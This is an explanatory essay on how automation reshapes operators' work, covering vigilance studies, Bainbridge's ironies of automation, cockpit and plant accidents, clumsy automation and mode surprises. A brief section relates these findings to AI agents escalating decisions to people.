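# How automation changes operators' work, and what escalation to a person should record

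## What operators of automated systems do

Automation moves work from people to machines, but it seldom removes people altogether, because someone remains responsible for the result. An operator is the person responsible for a process that a machine partly or wholly runs, such as a chemical reaction, a flight or a power network. Psychologists and engineers have studied operators since the Second World War, when aircrews had to spend hours watching radar screens on which almost nothing happened.

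Consider an operator in a chemical plant who used to hold the temperature of a reactor by hand. He read a gauge, compared the reading with the temperature he wanted, opened or closed a steam valve a little, waited, and read the gauge again. A controller now does this. It measures the temperature, computes the difference from a target value (the setpoint) and moves the valve to shrink the difference, over and over, all day. The operator still has to:

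- choose the setpoint, and change it when the plant switches to another product;
- check that the controller is holding the temperature, and that its sensor reads true;
- watch the equipment that the controller does not govern, such as pumps;
- write readings and unusual events in the log;
- tell the next shift, and the people further down the line, about anything that affects them;
- switch back to manual control if the controller fails, steady the process and find the fault, or call someone who can.

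Some of this work is older than the controller. Checking the controller is new, and so is taking over from it.

Operators of real equipment have much the same tasks. *PIC HVAC Controller* (Norrod, 1998) documents a temperature controller for an equipment room at the Green Bank Telescope. Its sections cover monitoring the controller, changing the setpoint, monitoring the air handler, reverting to the previous controllers and troubleshooting. The fallback was an older automatic system rather than manual control, but a person still had to decide when to use it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) identified two kinds of task that remain for operators in process plants generally: monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either calling a more experienced operator or taking over.

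### The Fitts list

The best-known early guidance on which tasks to give to machines comes from a plan for research on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Frick and colleagues, a group of ten psychologists, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. The two lists, which engineers came to call the Fitts list, ran roughly as follows.

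| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing many different things at once |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
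| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a principle | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one flight experiment that the group cited, pilots flew blindfolded until they had lost their bearings, then looked at their instruments and tried to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The group described other entries as "little better than informed opinions". The entries on patterns and induction are now dated because the comparison was with the machines of 1951.

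A designer who works from such a list goes through the functions of a system one at a time and gives each to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Later researchers rejected the assumption behind this procedure, that the task and the rest of the work stay the same when the task moves from a person to a machine. When the plant controller takes over valve adjustments, for example, the operator also loses a way to learn how fast the reactor heats up and to notice that the valve has begun to stick.

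Fitts and colleagues came across air traffic control centres that had installed new flight progress boards, on which controllers keep track of aircraft. In most centres, the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. As an unintended result, the assistant could no longer help with much of the work and learned little of it on the job, so the authorities faced the prospect of opening special schools to train controllers. The group also expected that pilots who relied heavily on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand, and that people would still make errors when calibrating and maintaining automatic equipment.

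### Supervisory control

Fitts and colleagues considered several possible futures for air traffic control, including one in which machines do the routine work and people watch, ready to take over in an emergency. They distrusted this arrangement because a person who takes over needs to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. He therefore has to stay alert and informed throughout, and they thought watching was one of the worst jobs for keeping anyone alert. They proposed the reverse, in which machines monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked somewhat like this, with people keeping the trains moving and mainly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

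Automation left many operators with the job of watching a system run. The National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* credits Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied people and machines as joint systems, with describing this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and intervenes when needed. For example, a plant operator types in a setpoint and lets the controller adjust the valve.

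Sheridan drew his examples largely from remotely operated machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and treated the operator's role as varying with the degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine performs. Brooks and Sheridan built a computer-controlled manipulator named SUPERMAN, described in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and supervised the machine as it carried out the well-defined subtasks.

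That division resembles the Fitts list, but it has a consequence the list leaves out. The operator now gets the unpredictable parts of the work without the routine parts that used to surround them, and mostly watches between interventions.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and a radar observer on board watched for the small blip that indicated one. The observers had extensive training and good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

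*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes Mackworth's Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one equal step each second. Participants had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

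*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. Shalev agreed on the timing but called the drop drastic and reported that performance stayed low afterwards. A 10 percent drop is fairly small, but it matters a good deal when the missed signal is a submarine. A break after the first half-hour restored performance fully.

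Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. He had some participants wait for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. He gave other participants a second display, which showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour, and warned them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference.

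Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes. But in several experiments of the 1960s, people watched complicated displays with between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals from the start. Practice also helps. After several hundred trials on a task that people could learn to do automatically, detection held steady throughout the session. Shalev's conclusion that sustained performance over long periods is "beyond human capacity" therefore fits a dull watch for a rare signal, but is too strong as a general rule.

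People may miss more signals as a watch goes on because they fail to perceive them, or because they see something but do not think it enough to report. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, separates these causes with two measures calculated from the rates of correct reports and false alarms. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well observers tell signals from everything else, and β measures how much evidence they require before reporting one. In a substantial number of vigilance studies, β rose during the watch while d′ did not fall. The observers had become more reluctant to report, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory.

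Mackworth's clock test is a poor model of a control room in some ways. A plant operator can walk about, talk, and rely on alarms. Fitts and colleagues conceded that people did monitor electrical substations and might in special cases do it more dependably than machines. They offered their claim that people are poor monitors as a hypothesis to test in real workplaces. But a plant's automatic controller may run for months without failing, so its failures are far rarer than the skips in Mackworth's test. An operator who has learned how rare they are has some reason to blame an odd reading on a bad sensor.

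### Workload and coordination

Watching can be tiring, but it leaves the hands free, and buyers of automation often expect it to lower the operator's workload. Whether it does depends on whether they measure the average workload or the peak, meaning the load in the busiest period. As an invented example, suppose the plant operator used to spend 20 minutes of every hour adjusting the valve during an eight-hour shift. With the controller, he spends 5 minutes an hour checking it, except in one hour when it fails and he works for all 60 minutes. His average workload falls from 20 minutes an hour to about 12, and a buyer who looked only at that figure would record a saving, even though his peak workload has tripled.

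Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, argued that automation should be judged by how its new demands are spread across quiet and busy periods, rather than by their average, and by whether people can still manage their work when a situation differs from the textbook case. They studied people responding to faults in several fields, and one of their cases also shows that monitoring may be only a small part of the work in a busy period.

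Several minutes into a space shuttle's ascent, a controller on the ground noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit. He and his colleagues recognised a leak and had to decide at once whether it was bad enough to abort the ascent. A quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the limit set in advance, so the flight continued. The controllers then told the flight director and the rest of the team. They planned to change the order in which the power units were shut down so that they could learn more about the fault, and the astronauts had to know of the change. Controllers of other systems, who had overheard the exchanges on shared voice channels, asked what the leak meant for them, as did the engineers who had designed the units. Meetings followed about the planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth.

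Noticing the drop was monitoring, but much of the work that followed was coordination, which means keeping people and machines that depend on one another informed, predictable to each other and able to redirect each other. An operator's display that supports monitoring very well may not help with coordination at all. Counting the gauges a person watches also doesn't show how many people that person will have to brief when a reading changes.

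### Escalation, escalating demands and AI agents

The shuttle case is an example of what Woods and Patterson call escalation. A fault in one part of a process spreads to others, and the people in charge have more to watch, more explanations to weigh and more colleagues to inform, all at an increasing pace. "Escalating demands" is a better name for this, because in organisations "escalation" also means passing a decision from an automated system, or from the person directly supervising it, to someone with the authority to make it.

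Escalation to a person and escalating demands can occur separately. An insurer's software that sends every claim above a certain sum to a manager escalates routinely, even when nothing is wrong. A plant operator alone at night with a spreading fault and forty alarms faces escalating demands, but there is no escalation to a person if he never calls anyone. When the two coincide, the decision tends to reach someone just when that person has the least time to understand it.

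AI agents now escalate to people, as automated systems in plants and cockpits do. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. It escalates when a step needs permission, when the goal leaves open a choice that a person should make, or when it cannot fix a failure.

The person who answers such a call is in a similar position to the plant operator. Both supervise work they no longer do themselves, and both may have to decide something at short notice about a process they were only watching. Both jobs therefore raise the question of how people's work changes when a machine takes over a task. They also raise the question of what to record when a decision goes back to a person, so that someone who was not there can later judge whether the decision was sound.

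## Bainbridge's argument of 1983

Three years before Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980), two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, raised many of the same worries about airliners in *Flight-Deck Automation*. They accepted that engineers could now automate many tasks pilots did by hand, but doubted that engineers always should, and suspected that cockpits might already have more automation than was good for safety. Their paper describes several accidents. Bainbridge drew on it for her own, which deals mainly with process plants and describes no particular accidents.

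### Accidents in automated cockpits

Wiener and Curry saw benefits in automation. Airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1974, after Congress required them, and far fewer aircraft had flown into terrain since. Automation could also save fuel, and according to one analysis they cited, a 3 percent saving would raise a large carrier's profits by 23 percent. But automatic equipment had also brought new kinds of accidents.

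In March 1979, a twin-engined Nord 262 of Swift Aire Lines took off from Los Angeles. It had an autofeather, a device that detects a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device is meant to prevent a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hose in its sensing mechanism had broken, and it feathered the right propeller although the right engine had lost no power. This led to the mistake the device was meant to prevent, as the crew shut down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

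Other crews failed to notice that the automatic equipment had stopped working. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying on autopilot at 2,000 feet near Miami while its crew tried to find out why a landing gear light had not come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral until it hit the ground. An altitude alert sounded, but nobody reacted. A Pan American 707 lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after a similar disengagement before its crew recovered. Wiener and Curry remarked that autopilots had a disconcerting way of failing "gracefully", so that the crew might notice nothing until the aircraft was far off its course or altitude.

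Alarms were only a partial answer. At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning went off just as a DC-9 was about to leave the ground. Both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before, but they could not safely assume this one was false too, so they braked and ran off the end of the runway. At Rochester in 1978, a captain continued the approach after three valid ground proximity warnings and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast. The number of alarms was also growing, from 188 separate warnings and alerts on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747.

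The evidence that pilots were losing their skill was weaker. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had named skill loss as a contributing factor. They relied on trainers who had noticed losses in pilots who used automatic equipment a great deal. One training manager wrote to them about good first officers who had spent only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When they moved to the older 707 to train as captains, they had become inactive or complacent, and the airline doubled their en route training time. Many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. These reports came from people well placed to judge, but nobody had compared the pilots with others who had flown by hand throughout. Wiener and Curry wrote that researchers still had to find out how quickly pilots lose skill and how much practice they need to keep it.

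### The tasks that designers leave over

Bainbridge presented her paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in 1982 and published it the following year. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect, and she found the first ironies in the attitude of designers. A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate him from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Bainbridge gave no figures for this. She explained that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some types of error are more likely to be reported than others, and because people disagree about where an error began.

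The designer also fails to eliminate the operator, who is left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. In the chemical plant, these might include starting the reactor from cold, dealing with an unusual batch of raw material, and working out why two sensors disagree. The tasks may have nothing else in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

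Bainbridge based this argument on how designers work and cited no survey of operators' jobs to support it. Still, it is hard to dispute for a plant where a person must take over when the automatic control fails. The designer left that task to the operator because he could not foresee every failure. Bainbridge then asked whether someone who has mostly been watching can take over.

### Why taking over is hard

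An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process. Bainbridge began with studies of operators making a step change, which moves a process from one steady level to another. To make a reactor ten degrees hotter, an experienced operator moves the valve a few times, and the temperature rises smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced operator opens the valve too far, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings above and below the target.

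She then stated that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. An operator who was once experienced may therefore be inexperienced after a long period of monitoring. The studies she cited compared experienced with inexperienced operators, and none followed skilled operators through months of disuse, so the decay was a plausible assumption in her paper.

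A skilled operator knows roughly what moving a valve will do and can act without waiting to see the effect, whereas one who is out of practice has to move it, wait and look. If the temperature then swings, he cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction, and each further correction adds to his work. He is also likely to be taking over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the person who takes over needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

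The operator also has to find the fault, and to do that he needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that a person who only monitors will lack this knowledge, because people easily recall what they use often, and because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Trainees who hear the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. She relied on general findings about memory and on her own earlier work on how operators think, and did not compare operators of manual and automated plants.

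If Bainbridge was right, an automated plant's early record can be misleading. Its first operators have usually run the process by hand, so they know things the new job does not teach. She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant might run well for years before anyone found out how much it had depended on those skills.

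Even operators who have kept their skill and knowledge need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage. She had found that operators in control mostly remember conclusions they will need later, rather than raw readings. For example, they remember that the reactor is heating faster than usual, or that they will have to cut the steam in ten minutes. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

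That figure describes operators' habit, not the shortest time in which someone could take over safely. An operator who had looked at the displays now and then would have a head start over one who had just walked in. But many failures allow only minutes or seconds, so a more exact figure would change little. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on. Bainbridge has since stressed that a display of the whole plant cannot make up for this, because people build their overview by thinking about the task.

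### Why watching and checking are hard

A plant might avoid these difficulties by asking the operator only to watch, and to call a supervisor if the automatic control misbehaves. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor will then be the one who is out of practice. Citing Mackworth, she also held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. This limit does not hold for every display, but it is a reasonable assumption for a controller that seldom fails.

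An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. The operator is unlikely to, because he has little reason to check equipment that has worked well for a long time.

Keeping a log was one traditional way to make operators look at their instruments. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She offered no study to support this, though anyone who has copied out a column of figures will recognise the experience. Her point also matters when someone reads the log later. If an operator enters hourly reactor temperatures of 178, 179, 181 and 182 degrees, a reader the next day sees a steady rise and may assume that the operator saw it too. The entries show only that he copied the gauge four times. If it matters whether he noticed the rise, the log has to include something he could not have written without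 noticing it, such as a remark on the cause.

Watching also requires the operator to know how the process should behave. This is easy when the temperature should stay at one value. In a batch process, the temperature may have to climb, hold and fall on a schedule, so a reading that is right at two o'clock can indicate trouble at three. The operator then needs special training or a display that shows the correct value at each moment.

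Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to monitor an automatic system that was installed because it does the job better than they do, and called this an impossible task. A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more variables than a person, more exactly and in less time, so nobody can repeat its calculations fast enough to check them as it works. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has little reason to prefer his own judgement when he disagrees with it.

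The argument rests on logic alone, but it is strongest when checking a decision takes the same ability as making it, which is often not the case. An operator who could never have calculated the best steam flow can still see that the reactor has passed its safe temperature. Checking becomes difficult when a bad decision produces no such sign, or produces one only after the damage is done.

Bainbridge argued that when an operator has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its sequence of decisions to see how far he agrees.

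Suppose the computer cuts the feed to the reactor, and the operator thinks this is wrong. If he can see that it read a temperature of 195 degrees and compared it with a limit of 190, he may accept the limit and suspect the sensor. If he can see only the final command, he has to accept or reject the decision as a whole. Bainbridge was thinking of the operator on duty, but someone who judges the decision a week later needs the same steps, which are available only if the system stored them. Wiener and Curry had similarly asked, in their guidelines for designers, for automatic systems whose operation the user can easily interpret. They left open whether a system should explain why it is making a change.

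Checking the computer also takes effort, which can cancel the benefit of its help. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath, presented in 1980, in which performance was worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

She thought that such a job would wear on people too. It is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to gain the skill that the responsibility demands. Her anecdotal evidence was one automated plant where operators switched back to manual control at night when no managers were there. The only systematic evidence she cited on the point, a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, was less unfavorable to automation. It found less stress and better health among operators whose processes were easy to control, whether manually or with adequate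 automatic equipment.

### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone in active control can do. She considered possible remedies and found that nearly all of them had limits, but she did not conclude that plants should go back to manual control.

Bainbridge recommended alarms where someone must notice a rare event quickly, and if necessary "alarms on alarms", which warn that an alarm has failed. In a large plant, operators also need help analysing the alarms, because a mass of flashing red lights will confuse them. A display can show the correct values beside the actual ones, but operators will stop looking at it if the control almost never fails, and a computer that can work out the correct values could do the comparison itself. Operators who are used to computer displays may struggle if these go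 blank in an emergency. She therefore supported a suggestion by two engineers, Jervis and Pope, that the most important readings should reach the control room by direct wiring, with software displays for the detail.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A good controller can hide a developing fault because it compensates for every change in the process. If the steam valve in the chemical plant slowly clogs, the controller opens it a little further each day and the temperature stays exactly on target. The operator notices nothing until the valve is fully open and the temperature begins to fall. Bainbridge proposed that the system also check for unusual movement, in this case of the valve. She noted that versions of the Fitts list counted the ability to degrade gracefully among the advantages of people over machines. She argued that designers should not copy this ability, because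 a machine whose performance declines gradually is harder to monitor. She cited Wiener and Curry, who had described the autopilots that disengaged without anyone noticing.

What to do once control has failed depends on the time available and the cost of stopping. Bainbridge's advice amounts to a scale:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The system shuts the process down automatically |
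| The process can safely be left for several minutes | The operator works out what is happening, then acts by hand |
| There is less time than that, but more than a few seconds | The operator buys time with responses practised until they need no thought, and the machine performs any actions he has no time for |
| The failure develops within a few seconds | The machine responds, whatever a reliable response costs to build |

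Automatic shutdown cannot be the general answer because some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep running. For the fastest failures, Bainbridge added that a plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift to maintain their manual skill. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to provide simulators instead. A very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. For fault finding, studies by Duncan, Marshall and Shepherd had shown that pictures of a control panel are adequate when an operator can recognise the fault from steady readings, but that faults that appear as changes over time require a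 simulator that shows those changes.

No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies and having them practise solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so operators have to notice when a procedure does not fit and fill in what is missing. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the usual remedies for human error. These remedies tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, yet few would succeed if people did not adapt to circumstances.

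The discussion of training ends with the paper's best-known irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms give operators practice in thinking about the process as part of their normal work, but operators who rarely have to intervene get no such practice. This conclusion is only as sound as the earlier steps it follows from. It also conflicts with the usual case for buying automation, because a company that has just paid for a very reliable system is unlikely to expect to spend more on training.

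In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge looked at ways to keep the operator in control with the computer assisting. Most of the experiments she cited are in this part, and their results were mixed. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they had a single variable to control, and better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. That suggests using automatic help when the load is high. But Sinaiko had observed in 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Bainbridge also speculated that a display could be too good, because people remember best what they have had to think about. An operator who takes in the state of the plant at a glance may learn little about how it works.

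### What later accidents bore out

Some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, according to a retrospective by Strauch (2017), *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's claims with accidents that happened after she wrote. He had taken part in several of the investigations he discussed.

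The closest match is the *Crown Princess*, a cruise ship whose automatic navigation system could adjust its steering to the state of the sea. The captain and his deputy gave the system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. Alarms warned that it had reached its turn limit, so the two officers raised the limit, which made the wandering worse. Then they handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the ship was turning more sharply than before. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering and set off a series of growing swings, until the ship leaned over by 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

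This is almost exactly what Bainbridge predicted for an operator who takes over and cannot tell a fault from his own misjudged corrections. The investigators listed as contributing factors the settings that the captain and his deputy entered while the ship was moving fast in fairly shallow water, their leaving the bridge before the ship was steady, and poor training on the navigation system. But Strauch reported nothing to suggest that the second mate had once steered well by hand and lost the skill. The case is therefore better evidence for Bainbridge's point about knowing the current state of a process than for her point about the decay of skill.

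In the 1980s, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections until it could correct no further, and the aircraft went into a spiral dive. The crew regained control with seconds to spare. Strauch used the case to show how monitoring suffers on a long flight. It also fits Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a failure until it is too late to deal with it calmly.

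The 2010 oil pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, showed the limits of alarms and of calling for help. Alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton almost at once, but the operators thought they indicated a gap in the column of oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. They ran the pumps twice to close it, which pushed more oil out of the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with them and, as Bainbridge had feared, understood the process no better than the operators did. The control centre corrected the mistake only after more than 17 hours and a report from someone at the site. Over 800,000 gallons escaped.

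Strauch found that pilots in three landing accidents, in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, left their airspeed to an automatic throttle and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. At Amsterdam, the aircraft slowed from the selected 144 knots to 107, too slow to stay in the air. The throttle had malfunctioned in the first two cases. At San Francisco it worked as designed, but it had switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and only a small visual cue on the display indicated this. That flight's airline required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, the simplest of Bainbridge's remedies.

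In one of his cases, a Jetstream 41 crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 after its captain let the speed fall too low on an approach in cloud and snow. The captain had earlier failed two flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. The autopilot had since flown such approaches for him. Automation had hidden his weak skill rather than eroded it, a possibility Bainbridge had not considered.

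Strauch also found that training had not grown as Bainbridge said it should in her closing irony. Companies tend to provide little more than regulators require, because training costs money and brings in no revenue. He cited a 2013 report in which the US Federal Aviation Administration found that many pilots learned to use their automatic systems during ordinary flights, without supervision.

These cases show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen, but not how often, because Strauch chose accidents that illustrated Bainbridge's points and a successful takeover rarely leads to an investigation. In *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues also used case studies to find the ironies in aviation, financial trading and cloud computing.

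Over the same period, flying became much safer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the most recent fatal commercial jet accident there was the San Francisco accident four years earlier. He credited better procedures, closer oversight, improved training and more reliable equipment, some of it automatic, such as systems that warn of terrain or other aircraft. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. She claimed that automation leaves people badly prepared for the failures that remain, not that it makes accidents more frequent overall. As those failures become rarer, operators get less practice in dealing with them.

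## Why automation adds work at the busiest moments

Bainbridge worried mostly about what happens when automatic control fails. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studying pilots and anaesthetists found that new computerised equipment often created extra work for its users even when it worked as its designers intended, and that this work tended to come when they were already busy.

Earl Wiener, who wrote the 1980 cockpit paper with Curry, called this clumsy automation. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defined it as a form of poor coordination between person and machine. The automation helps in quiet periods but burdens operators when the workload is at its peak, the situation is critical or events are moving fast.

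Suppose a plant operator works a five-hour shift. Four hours are quiet, but in the fifth the plant changes over to another product. The company installs a computer that makes most of the routine adjustments. At the changeover, the operator has to enter a new program, check that the computer has accepted it and watch what it does. These tasks take him 8 minutes more than the computer saves him.

| | Before automation | After automation |
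|---|---|---|
| Work in each of the four quiet hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Work in the busy hour | 50 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Total work over the shift | 170 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Share of the busy hour taken up | 83% | 97% |

The operator's total work falls by 42 percent, but his spare time during the changeover drops from 10 minutes to 2. If a colleague calls about a noisy pump and needs him for 5 minutes, he can no longer fit the call in, even if nothing has broken.

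### What pilots said about their workload

Airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer-driven colour displays replaced many of the dials, came into service in the 1980s. Most also had a flight management computer. Once the pilots have programmed it, it can guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off through landing. Its makers claimed it would reduce workload, which mattered because airlines wanted to fly large jets with two pilots and no flight engineer.

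Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews who flew the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. He asked how strongly they agreed with each of 36 statements. The 757 was the first automated aircraft for most of the pilots, and by the second round of questions their median experience on it was 1,100 hours. They were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. They split almost evenly, with few in between, on the statement that automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor.

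In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a later summary of his cockpit studies, Wiener listed workload as something automation might increase or decrease. Pilots did less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. They also spent less time looking out of the window near airports, where there is most to see.

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at another airline in 1998. On average, these pilots disagreed slightly with the statement that automation does not reduce workload, scoring it 2.69 on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement and 3 was neutral. But they were more inclined than Wiener's pilots to agree that they sometimes spent longer setting up and managing the automation than they would have spent flying by hand. The researchers suggested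 that company policy might explain the difference, or that denser air traffic now forced pilots to reprogram the computer more often in flight. Only about one in five of the 2,909 pilots who received the survey returned it, so the averages may not represent the whole fleet.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more likely to think that automation saved work, but pilots with more total flying hours were less likely to think so. Those who disliked the new equipment may simply have been comparing it with more years of working without it.

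*Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) concluded that whether glass cockpits raised or lowered workload was still an open question. In the one simulator comparison it described, crews of the older DC-9 and of its glass-cockpit successor, the MD-88, flew the same scenario, and the MD-88 crews rated their workload slightly higher. In their own interviews at Continental Airlines, Wiener and colleagues often heard pilots of the advanced aircraft say "I've never been so busy in my life", but asking pilots for their opinion is a weak way to measure workload.

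The question may have stayed open partly because it has no single answer. A pilot asked about "total workload" has to combine hours of cruising, when the computer does nearly everything, with twenty minutes of descent, when he may have to reprogram it while talking to air traffic control. Two pilots with identical experiences could give opposite answers, depending on which part of the flight they had in mind.

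A pilot's confidential report to NASA shows how work can pile up during a descent. Air traffic control told the crew to cross a certain point at 24,000 feet. The pilot, who was still in training on the aircraft, and the training captain discussed how best to enter this in the computer. They began the descent and kept programming with their heads down. The pilot had mistakenly selected 10,000 feet, and neither man noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. By then they were passing 22,000 feet, and they levelled out at 21,000. Flying the descent by hand would have kept at least one of them looking at the altimeter.

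The problem is worse on short flights, which have little quiet time to recover the time lost. In 1997 the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped Mesa Airlines from flying between Fort Worth and Houston because of the workload that automation caused on such a short trip. A DC-9 pilot wrote to a trade magazine that he could set up his own aircraft for the same flight in ten seconds or less. One buyer of a new regional jet ordered it without a flight management system, mainly because pilots would spend too much time looking down at the system and gain nothing from it on short routes.

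### Automation surprises

Programming takes time, and pilots also have to keep track of what the computer will do. An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Usually the system is working correctly, and its users are mistaken about how they set it up.

Most surprises in cockpits involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Woods and colleagues gave the example of an alarm clock. Someone who sets an old clock with hands may be off by a few minutes. With a digital clock, they can set the alarm to the exact minute but can also choose 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. and be off by twelve hours.

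In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots using flight management computers, which had many modes. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation, and had to know when to use each and how to switch smoothly between them. The computer could also change mode by itself as the aircraft moved from one phase of flight to the next. Sarter and Woods found that pilots easily lost track of the automation when events moved fast, and that they missed mode changes they had not made themselves, especially during descent and approach in busy airspace.

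Pilots dealt with this by using less of the automation. When air traffic control changed its instructions more often, they tended to drop the flexible modes and fly more directly, which they called "escaping" from the computer. This was sensible, but they gave up the computer's help when they had the most to do. They also tended to stay proficient in only some of the modes, and they could recite some of what they had learned in training but not apply it in flight.

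Automation could also make it harder for pilots to follow each other's actions, because typing into a keypad shows a colleague much less than turning a control wheel does. Sarter and Woods found that crews could lose their shared picture of the situation this way, just when an unusual event required them to work closely together.

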